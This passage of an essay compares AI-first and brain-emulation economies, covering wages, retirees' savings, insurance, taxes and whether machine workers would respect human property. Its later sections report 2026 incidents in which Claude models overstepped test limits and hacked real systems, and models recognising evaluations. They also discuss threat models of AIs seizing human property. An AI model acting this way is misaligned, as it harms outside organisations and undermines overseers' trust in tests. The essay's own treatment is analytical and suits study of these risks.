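Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work that customers value partly because a human does it. It could include jobs that are mostly automated, such as a doctor's, if patients would pay more for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. In one of his experiments, which used real money, people offered far more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but their offers for the AI-made print didn't change. Imas thinks the unique print felt like a connection with the artist.

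Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman experts were always available. If Imas is right about some services, no amount of computing power can replace the human, so Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply to them. The labour share could then stay high, because machine-made goods might become so plentiful that people would see little value in having more and would spend most of their money on one another's services.

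Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, accepts in the same interview that this could happen but doesn't expect it. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who knew only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. If told that machines would make everything except the singing, the Mongolian might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

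The evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors has grown enormously, yet spending on computing has fallen as a share of the economy, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites. People have therefore run out of valuable uses for computing almost as fast as it has become cheaper. But Patel also reports that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. Smarter models have given people new uses for the same chip.

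Wealthy people's preferences may affect demand for human workers more than those of typical consumers. Someone who always wants more factories or spacecraft saves more than someone who is content, and so ends up with a larger share of the world's wealth. Trammell points out that such people already exist. In the past their heirs or foundations usually spent the money, but this might change if people lived much longer. If most spending eventually came from such investors, little of it would go to human workers, however much everyone else liked human baristas.

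Imas stresses that economists have almost no data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. An em singer or therapist has a human mind and human memories, so customers who refuse an AI therapist might accept an em. If they did, the relational sector would protect human jobs better in the AI-first scenario than in the em-first one. If Caplan is right that people would feel little sympathy for ems, the sector might protect those jobs equally in both.

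### Living on capital

Hanson expects all humans to retire at about the same time, when ems take their jobs. In his talk, he says that humans start the em era owning all the capital, and that if the economy doubles every month, so does their capital. Their share of the world's wealth falls as ems acquire property, but their total wealth rises quickly. Caplan objected on Econlib when Hanson called these people "marginalized", arguing that they would be rich and ultimately in charge. He compared them to shareholders in a car company, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars.

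The comparison fits people who own shares, but many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson says they will starve if they have no assets, no insurance and no arrangement under which others share with them. He observes that some past societies made such arrangements and others did not, and he expects the same variety in future. Here we assume that ems or AI would leave human property alone, though whether they would is a separate question.

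Consider someone who loses her job with $100,000 in savings and spends $40,000 a year, which she pays at the end of each year. If her savings are S at the start of a year and earn a return r, she ends the year with

S × (1 + r) − $40,000

| | 7% return | 100% return | 7% for two years, then 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $67,000 | $160,000 | $67,000 |
| After two years | $31,700 | $280,000 | $31,700 |
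| After three years | Nothing | $520,000 | $23,400 |
| After four years | Nothing | $1,000,000 | $6,800 |
| After five years | Nothing | $1,960,000 | Nothing |

A retiree whose yearly spending equals 40% of her initial savings needs a 40% annual return to break even. At 7%, she runs out of money before the end of the third year. At 100%, roughly the return if the economy doubled every year, she becomes a millionaire in four years. If returns stayed at 7% for two years before rising to 100%, she would still run out of money, but if they rose after one year, her money would last.

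Falling prices would help in the same way as high returns. If the price of everything she buys halved each year, her yearly bills would be $40,000, $20,000, $10,000 and so on. They would never add up to more than $80,000, so her savings would last forever even if they earned nothing. Trammell calls high returns and falling prices two sides of the same coin, but warns against confusing them with growth in the number of machines. If one robot could build 100 robots in a year, its owner would have many more robots, but each might be worth far less. Not all prices would fall, and rent and human services might take up a growing part of her budget.

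What people own also matters. Hanson has long advised people to diversify into assets that don't depend on wages, and in his 1994 essay he gives the same advice for a future in which AI comes first. Patel and Trammell argue that homes are a poor choice because much of a home's value comes from being near other people and it contributes little to making AI or robots. In the em-first scenario, Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. Most houses would be outside those cities, though a house on the site of one might make its owner rich.

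Shares in the whole economy are a safer choice, although funds that track the stock market can miss private companies. Trammell estimates that private companies make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and expects the main AI developers to go public soon. Imas thinks much depends on whether AI resembles electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If AI resembles electricity, nearly every company would profit from using it, so an ordinary fund would capture most of the gains.

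### Is a gradual changeover harder?

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said the change to an em economy could take just five years once ems appeared, so people should prepare beforehand rather than wait for clear signs. How much warning they get depends on which technology arrives last. Everyone can anticipate ems if only cheaper computers are still needed, but the last discovery could come as a surprise if it is an accurate model of brain cells.

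A gradual AI changeover gives more warning but may leave a longer gap between the first lost wages and rapid growth. The interview with Patel discusses this as the "messy middle", a term from the researcher Molly Kinder, when AI takes many people's jobs without creating enough new wealth to compensate them. Suppose an AI costs $95,000 a year and replaces a worker who earned $100,000. The employer saves $5,000, far too little to cover the worker's old salary. Taxing the AI's suppliers could raise more, but there would be little profit to tax if they spent most of the $95,000 on chips and power.

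Trammell considers such a period possible but probably short. AI good enough to replace many workers would usually also be cheap enough to raise returns and lower prices, so even small savings would buy a lot. Patel adds that a program able to replace all software engineers could probably do much other office work, so the total cost savings would be large.

Imas worries more about politics, because a slow loss of good jobs might never prompt governments to act as they would in an emergency. He says a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and that the pandemic showed governments can respond quickly to one. An example of a slower loss is the replacement of American telephone operators, which took from about 1920 to 1940 even though the machines already existed. The operators found other work, but often for lower pay.

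In Restrepo's model, a long changeover could be smooth or abrupt for workers, depending on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually as it becomes more plentiful. Workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as software can do it. Some workers suddenly lose income, while those whose tasks are not yet automated can earn unusually high wages for a time. When machines take over the last task that uses a particular skill, pay for that skill drops at once to the cost of replacing it.

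A gradual changeover is therefore probably harder on people who lose their jobs first and have little saved, because they would face years of ordinary investment returns while most voters still had jobs. It is easier on people who can work and save for another decade. An em changeover would treat people more equally, but nearly everyone would lose their wages at once. Growth might then speed up sooner, but factories would still need time to build hardware, and in the example above two years was too long to wait.

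### Insurance, public funds and taxes

Hanson's preferred remedy is insurance that workers buy before machines take their jobs. His design on Overcoming Bias starts with a precisely defined event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a certain date. A seller then splits a share of a worldwide investment fund into two claims. One becomes the whole share if the event happens, and the other does if it doesn't. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. No insurer can go bankrupt, because the fund share already exists and will go to whoever holds the winning claim. If a fund share costs $100 and the first claim sells for $5, the second should sell for $95. The prices would also show how likely investors thought the event was.

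Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. The policy would pay out $30,000 in assets, equal to one year's wages. If the economy then doubled every year, those assets could yield $30,000 a year, and the worker could retire on that income. At a 7% return, she would need about $430,000 to replace her wage permanently, and the insurance would cost about $4,300 a year. The $300 policy is therefore adequate only if growth speeds up immediately.

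The policy also fits a sudden changeover much better than a gradual one. In the earlier example of ten groups of tasks, AI took 36 years to do all the work. If 60% of people were in the labour force at the start and that share fell in proportion to the remaining work, it would fall below 35% in year 16 and below 10% only in year 30. That decline would be too slow to count as the event, so the policy would never pay, although nearly everyone had lost their jobs. A longer time limit would solve that problem but raise the price. People who lost their jobs early could sell their claims if investors by then expected the event, but for less than their full value.

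In his 1994 essay, Hanson proposed that people also be free to exchange part of their future wages for shares in a fund. Whoever bought the wages would bear the risk that they disappeared. Both schemes have the weakness that people with low pay can afford little, and those who don't expect to lose their jobs may buy nothing.

Governments could instead buy each person a portfolio of shares, a policy called universal basic capital. Imas prefers ownership to regular payments in one respect, because people who relied on a government cheque for basic needs would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. But the government would have to choose the right shares, and they might not yield enough in time to help someone who loses her job within six months. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes to a guaranteed minimum, could protect that person as soon as it became law. Imas expects countries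 to need several such policies together. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns.

Trammell separates how a government raises money from how it uses that money. For example, a government could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone, without seizing any particular company. In the AI-first scenario, governments will have to make some change of this kind, because taxes on wages raise less and less as labour's share of income falls.

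Hanson warns that a country or city that taxes only its own residents could still fail if the profitable machines are elsewhere. Poor countries are especially exposed because they own little of the AI industry. Trammell recommends that they start investing in it now, through a national fund or by subsidising citizens who invest, while continuing to train workers in case AI advances slowly.

Taxing ems raises different problems. Hanson argued in 1994 that governments should tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. If each copy counts as a person, this tax would take from the poor to give to the rich. It also couldn't be very high. For example, a free em that earned $1,200 and cost $1,000 to run could pay at most $200. Most of the revenue would have to come from owners of hardware, land and power stations, much as in the AI-first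 scenario.

Ordinary welfare rules might even move money from humans to ems. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution* that typical ems would have lower incomes than the poorest humans, so a system that taxed the rich to help the poor would favour ems. Governments could allow for an em's lower living costs, but they might then encourage or require humans to become ems before receiving aid. Equal payments would do little for humans if ems greatly outnumbered them. With 8 billion humans and a trillion ems, less than 1% of the money would go to humans. Today's AI has no claim to such payments, so sharing the proceeds among humans would be simpler in the AI-first scenario, unless lawmakers gave AI systems the same rights.

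## Would machine workers respect the property of retired humans?

People can live on investments only if whoever runs the economy lets them keep what they own. Hanson thinks ems would have good reasons to let retired humans keep their property, because both would depend on the same laws and markets. His reasons are sound, but they might not hold for long, since ems could live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. These reasons apply less well to AI, which could have goals that nobody intended and currently owns nothing it could lose. However, developers can already test how AI behaves, while no ems exist to test.

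### Why workers don't rob pensioners

Today's workers could easily take pensioners' savings by force. In a passage of *The Age of Em* reprinted on Econlib (2016), Hanson says they don't because robbing pensioners would threaten the legal, financial and political system on which workers also rely, and because many workers have close ties to retired people. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans in peace for the same reasons.

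His hope depends on ems relying on the same institutions as humans, or on closely connected ones, and keeping many social ties to humans. He also assumes that theft from humans would endanger property among ems. If ems could rob humans and still feel safe from one another, their institutions would survive the theft.

Hanson argues that ems would have a reason to respect retired humans' property because, like human workers, they will retire one day. He told MIT IDE that an em's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would have to retire to a slower speed. Ems don't expect to become human, but a retired em would be much like a human in being slow, out of date and unable to earn a living. If working ems robbed humans for being useless, they would set a dangerous precedent for their own retirement.

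Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes a similar argument about AI in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. His main historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

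The Bolsheviks also robbed people who were running farms and factories, whereas retired humans would produce nothing. Filan therefore suggests that AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and that productive AIs would have little to fear. Assadi replies that any AI may become obsolete, so most would not want such a rule. Even the best AIs, which expected to stay useful, might hesitate if weaker AIs responded by striking or demanding more pay.

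This reply works better for ems than for other AI. Owners can't improve an em's mind much, so an em can expect to fall behind eventually. Developers might build other AI that could keep upgrading itself, or that didn't care what happened to it after it retired.

Groups also easily decide that someone else is a special case. Filan points out that people kill pigs without worrying that they are teaching future AI to kill humans. Assadi answers that most people have never considered that possibility, and that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights either. Ems or AI might still easily decide that biological humans are a special case.

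Copying also makes theft more tempting. A conqueror who seizes land has to wait for children to grow up and farm it, but an em or AI that seizes computers can run more copies of itself on them immediately. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so the victims could destroy them and leave the thief with nothing.

### Would ems and humans share institutions?

The difference in speed would make it hard for ems and humans to use the same courts. If a court for ems running at 1,000 times human speed gave parties 30 subjective days to answer a claim, a human would have 43 minutes. A case that took a human court one year would last 1,000 subjective years for those ems. Ems would need their own courts, and humans would need ems to represent them there.

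Humans and ems could still own shares in the same companies and trade in the same markets. Retired ems would also need laws that protect slow owners, and those laws could protect humans too. Hanson's condition that institutions be closely connected therefore seems achievable, though humans would depend on fast agents whose work they could hardly check.

The law might also exclude ems from the start, as Caplan expects. An em that belonged to someone else and owned nothing would have little to lose if property became insecure. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. After the Haitian revolution, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in Haiti. So freeing ems could make human retirees much safer, even if it made little difference to their incomes.

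Shared institutions don't always protect the weaker side. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and had adopted modern farming and a government modelled partly on the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, and he is probably right. Hanson argues that ems would have a reason not to rob humans, but people in power sometimes ignore such reasons.

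The temptation would also depend on how much humans owned. If humans own a share s of all wealth and ems own the rest, seizing everything would multiply the ems' wealth by

1 / (1 − s)

By seizing human property, ems could become ten times as rich if humans owned 90% of all wealth, but only about 1% richer if humans owned 1%. A 1% gain would hardly justify even a small risk of economic collapse. The possible gain would be largest at the beginning, when humans own nearly everything, but ems would still be few then and would remember their human friends and families well.

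### Small risks over many generations

Caplan's main objection is that fast ems would have far more opportunities to turn on humans than the comparison with pensioners suggests. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, or about 33 generations of 30 years. If each generation has the same chance p of starting a violent conflict with humans, the chance of at least one conflict in n generations is

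1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the results for one year and for two, since Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two.

| Risk in each generation | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 28% |
| 1% | 28% | 48% |

Caplan gave a risk of 0.5% per generation and about 40% per year. These figures agree only if a year contains about 100 generations, so he must have assumed either ems about three times as fast or generations of about ten years. The length of a generation is somewhat arbitrary for ems, who don't age or have children in the usual way. If we count century-long careers instead, a year contains only ten of them, and a 1% risk in each adds up to about 10%.

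Hanson replied on Econlib that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Neither point is an objection to the arithmetic, and Caplan responded by asking again whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

One possible answer is that the risks are correlated across generations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that em institutions turn out badly, and that each generation has a 10% chance of attacking humans if they do and no chance if they don't. The first generation's risk is 1%, as in the last row of the table, but the risk over a year is just under 10% instead of 28%. The cumulative risk never exceeds 10%, however many generations pass, because each peaceful generation makes it more likely that the institutions are sound. Something like this seems plausible for ems, since laws and customs can last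 for centuries. Some of the ems who first agreed to respect human property might also still be alive hundreds of subjective years later.

Caplan expects the risk to rise instead. He argues on Econlib that within a few generations ems would develop a radically separate identity and social network, which could lead to genocidal conflict. If the risk started at 0.1% and grew by 0.1 percentage points each generation, it would reach 3.3% by the end of the first year, and the total risk for the year would be about 43%.

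One attack could also encourage others. Filan imagines many AIs, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. After the first theft, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi agrees that this is concerning, but thinks the others might punish the thief to protect the system. The same could happen among ems.

We don't know which of these patterns is right, but Caplan's objection is right in one respect. If the risk were the same in every generation, keeping the annual risk below 1% would require a risk of no more than about 0.03% per generation, or one conflict in 3,300 generations. Five thousand years of recorded history contain fewer than 170 generations, so even a perfect record of peace between workers and pensioners could not establish that the risk was so low.

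Caplan doesn't expect ems to attack, because he thinks copies of docile people would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He uses the 40% figure to criticise Hanson's scenario, in which ems keep the ordinary range of human motives. But docility might not protect retirees, because docile workers could follow a hostile em manager as readily as a friendly human owner.

### AI with unintended goals

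Caplan is less worried about AI than about human-like ems. He expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business as long as AI is psychologically robot-like. But an AI without human ambition or resentment could still be dangerous if its training gave it a goal that its developers didn't intend. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Even with no hostility towards humans, it would prefer to turn their property into paperclips. Assadi thinks that even this AI might prefer to work, invest its wages and buy paperclips if it couldn't win a revolution on its own.

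In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay, Hanson expects many organisations to supply many competing AIs under ordinary law. He thinks an AI that misbehaves would mostly hurt its owners and customers, so they have good reason to test and monitor it. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more than the owners, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

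He does not rule out what he calls a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes human property and most humans die. He gives two main reasons to think it unlikely. He expects people to design AI to think and act roughly like humans, so that it fits into human jobs and other roles. More importantly, he thinks people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and AI could have the same motive. Anyone who starts one grabby revolution also has to worry about becoming the target of the next. He adds that it would be a mistake to enslave AIs that might resent it.

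The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds both reasons too weak. In an essay on Hanson's complaint that people treat AI as a hostile "other", he argues that training an AI to fit into the economy doesn't guarantee that its values will resemble human ones. An employee who does excellent work may care about the job, the salary or a chance to rob the safe, and an employer may not be able to tell which from the work alone. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that laws protecting humans will still bind AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power, because any punishment would then have to come from other AIs.

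Hanson would presumably answer that other AIs would want to punish any AI that took retired humans' property. One reader of Carlsmith compares AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces but don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might likewise have conflicting interests and ally with humans against one another. Another reader replies that this helps humans only if many AIs are reliably on their side. A war between two coalitions of AIs could ruin human retirees whichever side won.

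The argument fails if one AI becomes much more capable than all the rest, because it would not need anyone else's trust. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* treats this possibility as the main disagreement between Hanson and his critics. One commenter objects that an AI's eventual superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another replies that companies have no good measure of dangerous abilities, and that a hostile AI would not reveal itself by losing customers before it was ready.

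Assadi accepts that his case for property rights depends on AI spreading gradually. He puts the chance that AI will rapidly improve its own software, without needing many more chips, at 5–10%. Some forecasters, such as Kokotajlo, consider very fast progress much more likely. Fast progress would leave less time to bring AI into human institutions, though it might not leave one AI in front, since several companies might advance at about the same pace.

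AIs currently have no property to protect, so Hanson's comparison with pensioners doesn't yet apply to them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They use game theory to argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. If AIs had these rights, the two sides could build trust through many small, profitable trades.

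According to Assadi, the proposal to give AIs property rights assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. Retired humans would have no labour worth selling, so they would have to rely on the AIs' interest in keeping property secure. Property rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth and influence, which would be dangerous if they later found a way to do without humans.

### Evidence from history and from tests

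Researchers know a great deal about how humans treat people weaker than themselves. Assadi's examples suggest that shared institutions help weaker people keep their property. Some royal houses in India kept their lands throughout British rule. In contrast, the Europeans who settled Tasmania after about 1800 shared no legal system with the people there and found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians, deported the survivors and kept the island.

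It is less clear how well such history applies to ems. Hanson expects most of them to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and nobody has observed what happens to a person's loyalties after several subjective centuries among copies of herself. Copies of one person would also tend to make similar choices, so if one came to think robbing humans was acceptable, millions of others might agree. Once ems exist, an owner could test one before relying on it by placing a copy in a virtual world where stealing looked easy and safe.

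Developers already run experiments of this kind on AI, and some of the results from 2026 are worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. That rate applies only to a model doing a hacking task without those safeguards, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI misbehaves in ordinary work.

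Claude models also broke into real computer systems in four other tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Few of those records would have offered a similar opportunity, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August because its first search had missed a set of records. This delay counts somewhat against Hanson's confidence that owners will notice problems quickly.

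Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were not trying to get rich or overthrow anyone. Hanson's argument doesn't cover this kind of failure, because fear of being robbed next can restrain someone who wants to keep property, but not an AI that owns nothing and damages other people's property to finish its work.

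Within about a month of disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic had changed some of its alignment and security practices. But the next model may have different faults, so one model's good record is only limited evidence about its successor. If companies released 20 major models a year and each had an independent 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw each year would be about 18%. Caplan's arithmetic can therefore apply to AI, with new models taking the place of new generations.

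Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its current models, under current safeguards, as low. It says it raised the rating from "very low" because the hacking incidents left it more uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways in which such assessments could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.

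Models recognise some tests. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that it thought it was being tested. In 43% of the test records, the investigators linked such signs to a specific choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A later model that behaves better in tests may therefore just be better at spotting them. Ems would cause the same difficulty, because an intelligent person who came across an unguarded fortune might well suspect a trap.

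Carlsmith's concern about power would remain even if no model could recognise a test. Developers can observe what an AI does when it thinks nobody is watching, but they do so while they can still switch it off. Retired humans would need machine workers to respect their property for years after humans had lost the ability to switch them off.

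## How long would each order last, and what would follow it?

Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time, which ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as one or two thousand years. AI would probably end it sooner, because he assumes AI will still have half its progress to make when ems arrive. The AI-first order has no obvious end. Developers would keep replacing old AI with better AI, and ems that arrived later would have to compete with AI for the same hardware.

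### Why a year or two?

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the economy doubled seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the em economy doubles every month and its era also lasts about ten doublings, that era would last about ten months. A new era might then follow, "perhaps even one that doubles in hours". Hanson calls these predictions fantastic and admits that they rest on a few data points. The industrial era's count isn't final, because that era hasn't ended.

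Slower growth would make the era last more calendar years, but it might not feel any longer to ems. Hanson expects ems to run just fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that their early training stays useful. If the economy doubled every year, ten doublings would take ten years, and ems running at 100 times human speed would fit a century into each. The whole era would again contain about 1,000 subjective years.

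For a typical em, such an era would not feel rushed. At 1,000 times human speed, an economy that doubles every month takes 83 subjective years to double, while Hanson puts today's doubling time at about 15 years. Retired humans would experience the same upheavals over a much smaller part of their lives. If em civilisation collapsed once every 2,000 subjective years on average, an em who worked for a subjective century would have about a 5% chance of living through a collapse, while a human would have about a 39% chance in a single calendar year, even if nobody meant retirees any harm.

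Retired ems who slow down are even more exposed. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme case in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. If running an em at human speed costs $100 a year, an em with $10 in savings and a 1% return could live on the interest at a thousandth of human speed. A night's sleep would then last about 11 months, and a war could destroy the data centre before the em woke up.

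Retirees' investments might be just as unsettled. In Overcoming Bias' *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson suggests that each era has had a major cycle about a third as long as its doubling time: ice ages, then the rise and fall of empires, then business cycles. An em cycle would last about a week. A kilo-em would experience one about every 19 subjective years, and a human would live through about 50 a year.

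In the same post, Hanson makes one of his few guesses about what comes after ems. Around the middle of each past era, people gained new ways to calculate and communicate that later made the next era possible, such as writing and mathematics among farmers. Ems might likewise develop a language for expressing brain states, or markets that combine everyone's beliefs about many related questions. Hanson calls this crude speculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it beforehand.

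### What could destabilise em society?

Hanson expects most em wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes competing clans with possibly billions of members each. Because ems would trust their clans more than people trust their families, clans would borrow money, answer in court for their members and act together in politics.

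Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, and that lobbying and constant change would be expensive. Such coalitions are unstable because a clan left out can offer one of the members a better deal. If three equal clans divide a budget by majority vote, two can take half each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the winners 60% and keep 40%, and the clan now left out can make a better offer in turn. Hanson expects ems to try many rules to limit this.

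Differences in speed would also cause trouble. Ems would cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times the one below, and faster ems would have higher status and a separate culture. Giving every em one vote would work badly, because the money that runs one em at human speed could run a million ems at a millionth of that speed. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. It would also leave humans with little influence, since 8 billion humans would have only as many votes as 8 million ems running at a thousand times human speed.

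Hanson is less sure about war. Low incomes make it more likely, but ems would mostly be subjectively old, and older people tend to prefer peace. A world of a few huge cities might have fewer small wars and more big ones. An em with a backup copy needn't fear death, though it would still fear the destruction of the hardware everyone depends on. Speed might help, since a missile with a half-hour flight would give kilo-ems three subjective weeks to negotiate.

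Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups much more united than Hanson's clans. In these "superorganisms", related ems would be ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. It could try teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best student. It could also test copies thoroughly for loyalty and delete each one before experience changed its values.

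Some people might find this acceptable. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A few willing people would be enough to start with, because when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage of ems outbid the others for computers.

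He expects the advantage to be greatest in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would see those losses as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat them as routine deletion and restore its numbers as it built new hardware. If its population doubled every month, this would take a little over three months.

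Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that organisms and organisations have often managed to share values on a small scale but rarely on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. If the group keeps only one master version, it loses much of this learning. He thinks ems could get most of Shulman's gains from property rights and contracts, for example by agreeing before they are copied that they will end when they can no longer pay for their hardware.

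This is convincing for ordinary production. The ems Hanson describes already use short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, for most of their work, so a superorganism would have little advantage over a clan. It is less convincing for war. A contract can get an em to accept that a copy will end after an hour's work, but it's much harder to see how a contract could get a whole city to accept losing nine tenths of its people. If Shulman is right about even a few cities, the others would have to arm against them or become more like them.

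### Would ems soon build AI?

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers critics who think that AI would appear a few hours after ems, making the em era too short to matter. As he presents their argument, a million copies of the best AI researchers, each 100 times as productive as an average one, could run at a million times human speed. The world has had only about a thousand average AI researchers at a time, so progress would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

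His own estimate starts from his forecast that AI needed about three more centuries at its past pace. The world economy, doubling every 15 years, would double 20 times in that period. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an em economy that doubles every month. He accepts that ems could help AI researchers by letting them inspect a working brain, but he compares this to learning programming from someone else's tangled machine code, and doubts that it would double the relative speed of AI research. Even if it did, five doublings would remain. But if half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems instead of from innovation, it would take twenty doublings to produce the innovation otherwise expected from ten.

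Hanson's best answer to the critics is that an early em economy couldn't afford the research team they imagine. Running an em a million times faster costs about a million times as much, so the team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed. If the em economy started with the labour of 10 billion humans and spent 1% of it on AI research, it would have to double about 13 times before it could afford the team. Developments in AI since he wrote this don't affect the argument.

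Hanson also argues that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, with progress rising roughly as the square root of their number where people have measured it. Alexander objects in his Slate Star Codex review that a study the book cites on research funding is about crops and government money, so it may not apply to AI. But even if the square root is right, it doesn't answer the critics' objection to Hanson's ten doublings. It cuts their 100-billion-fold increase to about 316,000-fold, which would still finish three centuries of work in about eight hours.

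Suppose, more realistically, that an em economy with the labour of 10 billion humans devotes 1% of it to AI research from the start. That is 100 million researchers, or 100,000 times the thousand in the critics' argument. By the square-root rule, progress is at first about 316 times as fast as before, and it speeds up as the economy doubles every month. If 150 years of work remain at the old pace, ems finish it in just over three months. A kilo-em would experience about 260 subjective years in that time, so there would still be an em era, but a much shorter one than Hanson expects.

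Hanson would probably object that ems could speed up research in every other field, so the rest of the economy would keep pace with AI. But factories and power stations take time to build, however clever their designers are. His estimate therefore depends on whether AI can improve much faster than the economy grows.

AI has advanced far beyond the few percent of the distance to human level that Hanson's forecast allowed for the years since 2012, while the world economy hasn't doubled even once. Some of this progress came from a surge in spending on chips, which can't outgrow the economy forever. But it shows that AI progress can outpace economic growth for at least a decade, and in Hanson's scenario the economy doubles ten times in only ten months.

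Recent experience with AI as a research assistant supports him more on diminishing returns. A tool such as Google's cuts the human checking of neuron maps eightyfold, but a project that spent half its time on checking would be only about twice as fast. Ems could also take over the remaining human work, which would remove many of these bottlenecks. But they couldn't speed up a chemical reaction, and in AI research they would compete with their own experiments for computing power.

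The weakest part of his reply is now the premise that ems would arrive when AI was only halfway to human level, and one reader has since commented below the post that it "has aged badly". If ems did come first, the length of the em era would depend on what had held AI back. If the obstacle was a missing idea, millions of fast em researchers might find it within months. If it was a legal ban, the era could last as long as the ems enforced it, which they might want to do because AI could take their jobs.

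Others have long seen emulation as a temporary stage. Salamon called it "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. In a comment on Alexander's review, Kokotajlo expected ems to create superintelligent AI after about two years. He thought their speed would make it easier for them to take care over safety but that fierce competition would discourage such care, and he found the prospect gloomy.

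### Could ems compete if AI came first?

Hanson thinks ems could still find work if they arrived after AI. On Overcoming Bias, he points out that ems would run on the same hardware as AI, so each task would go to whichever software did it better. He expects both to be used, perhaps for a long time, because mental work is so varied.

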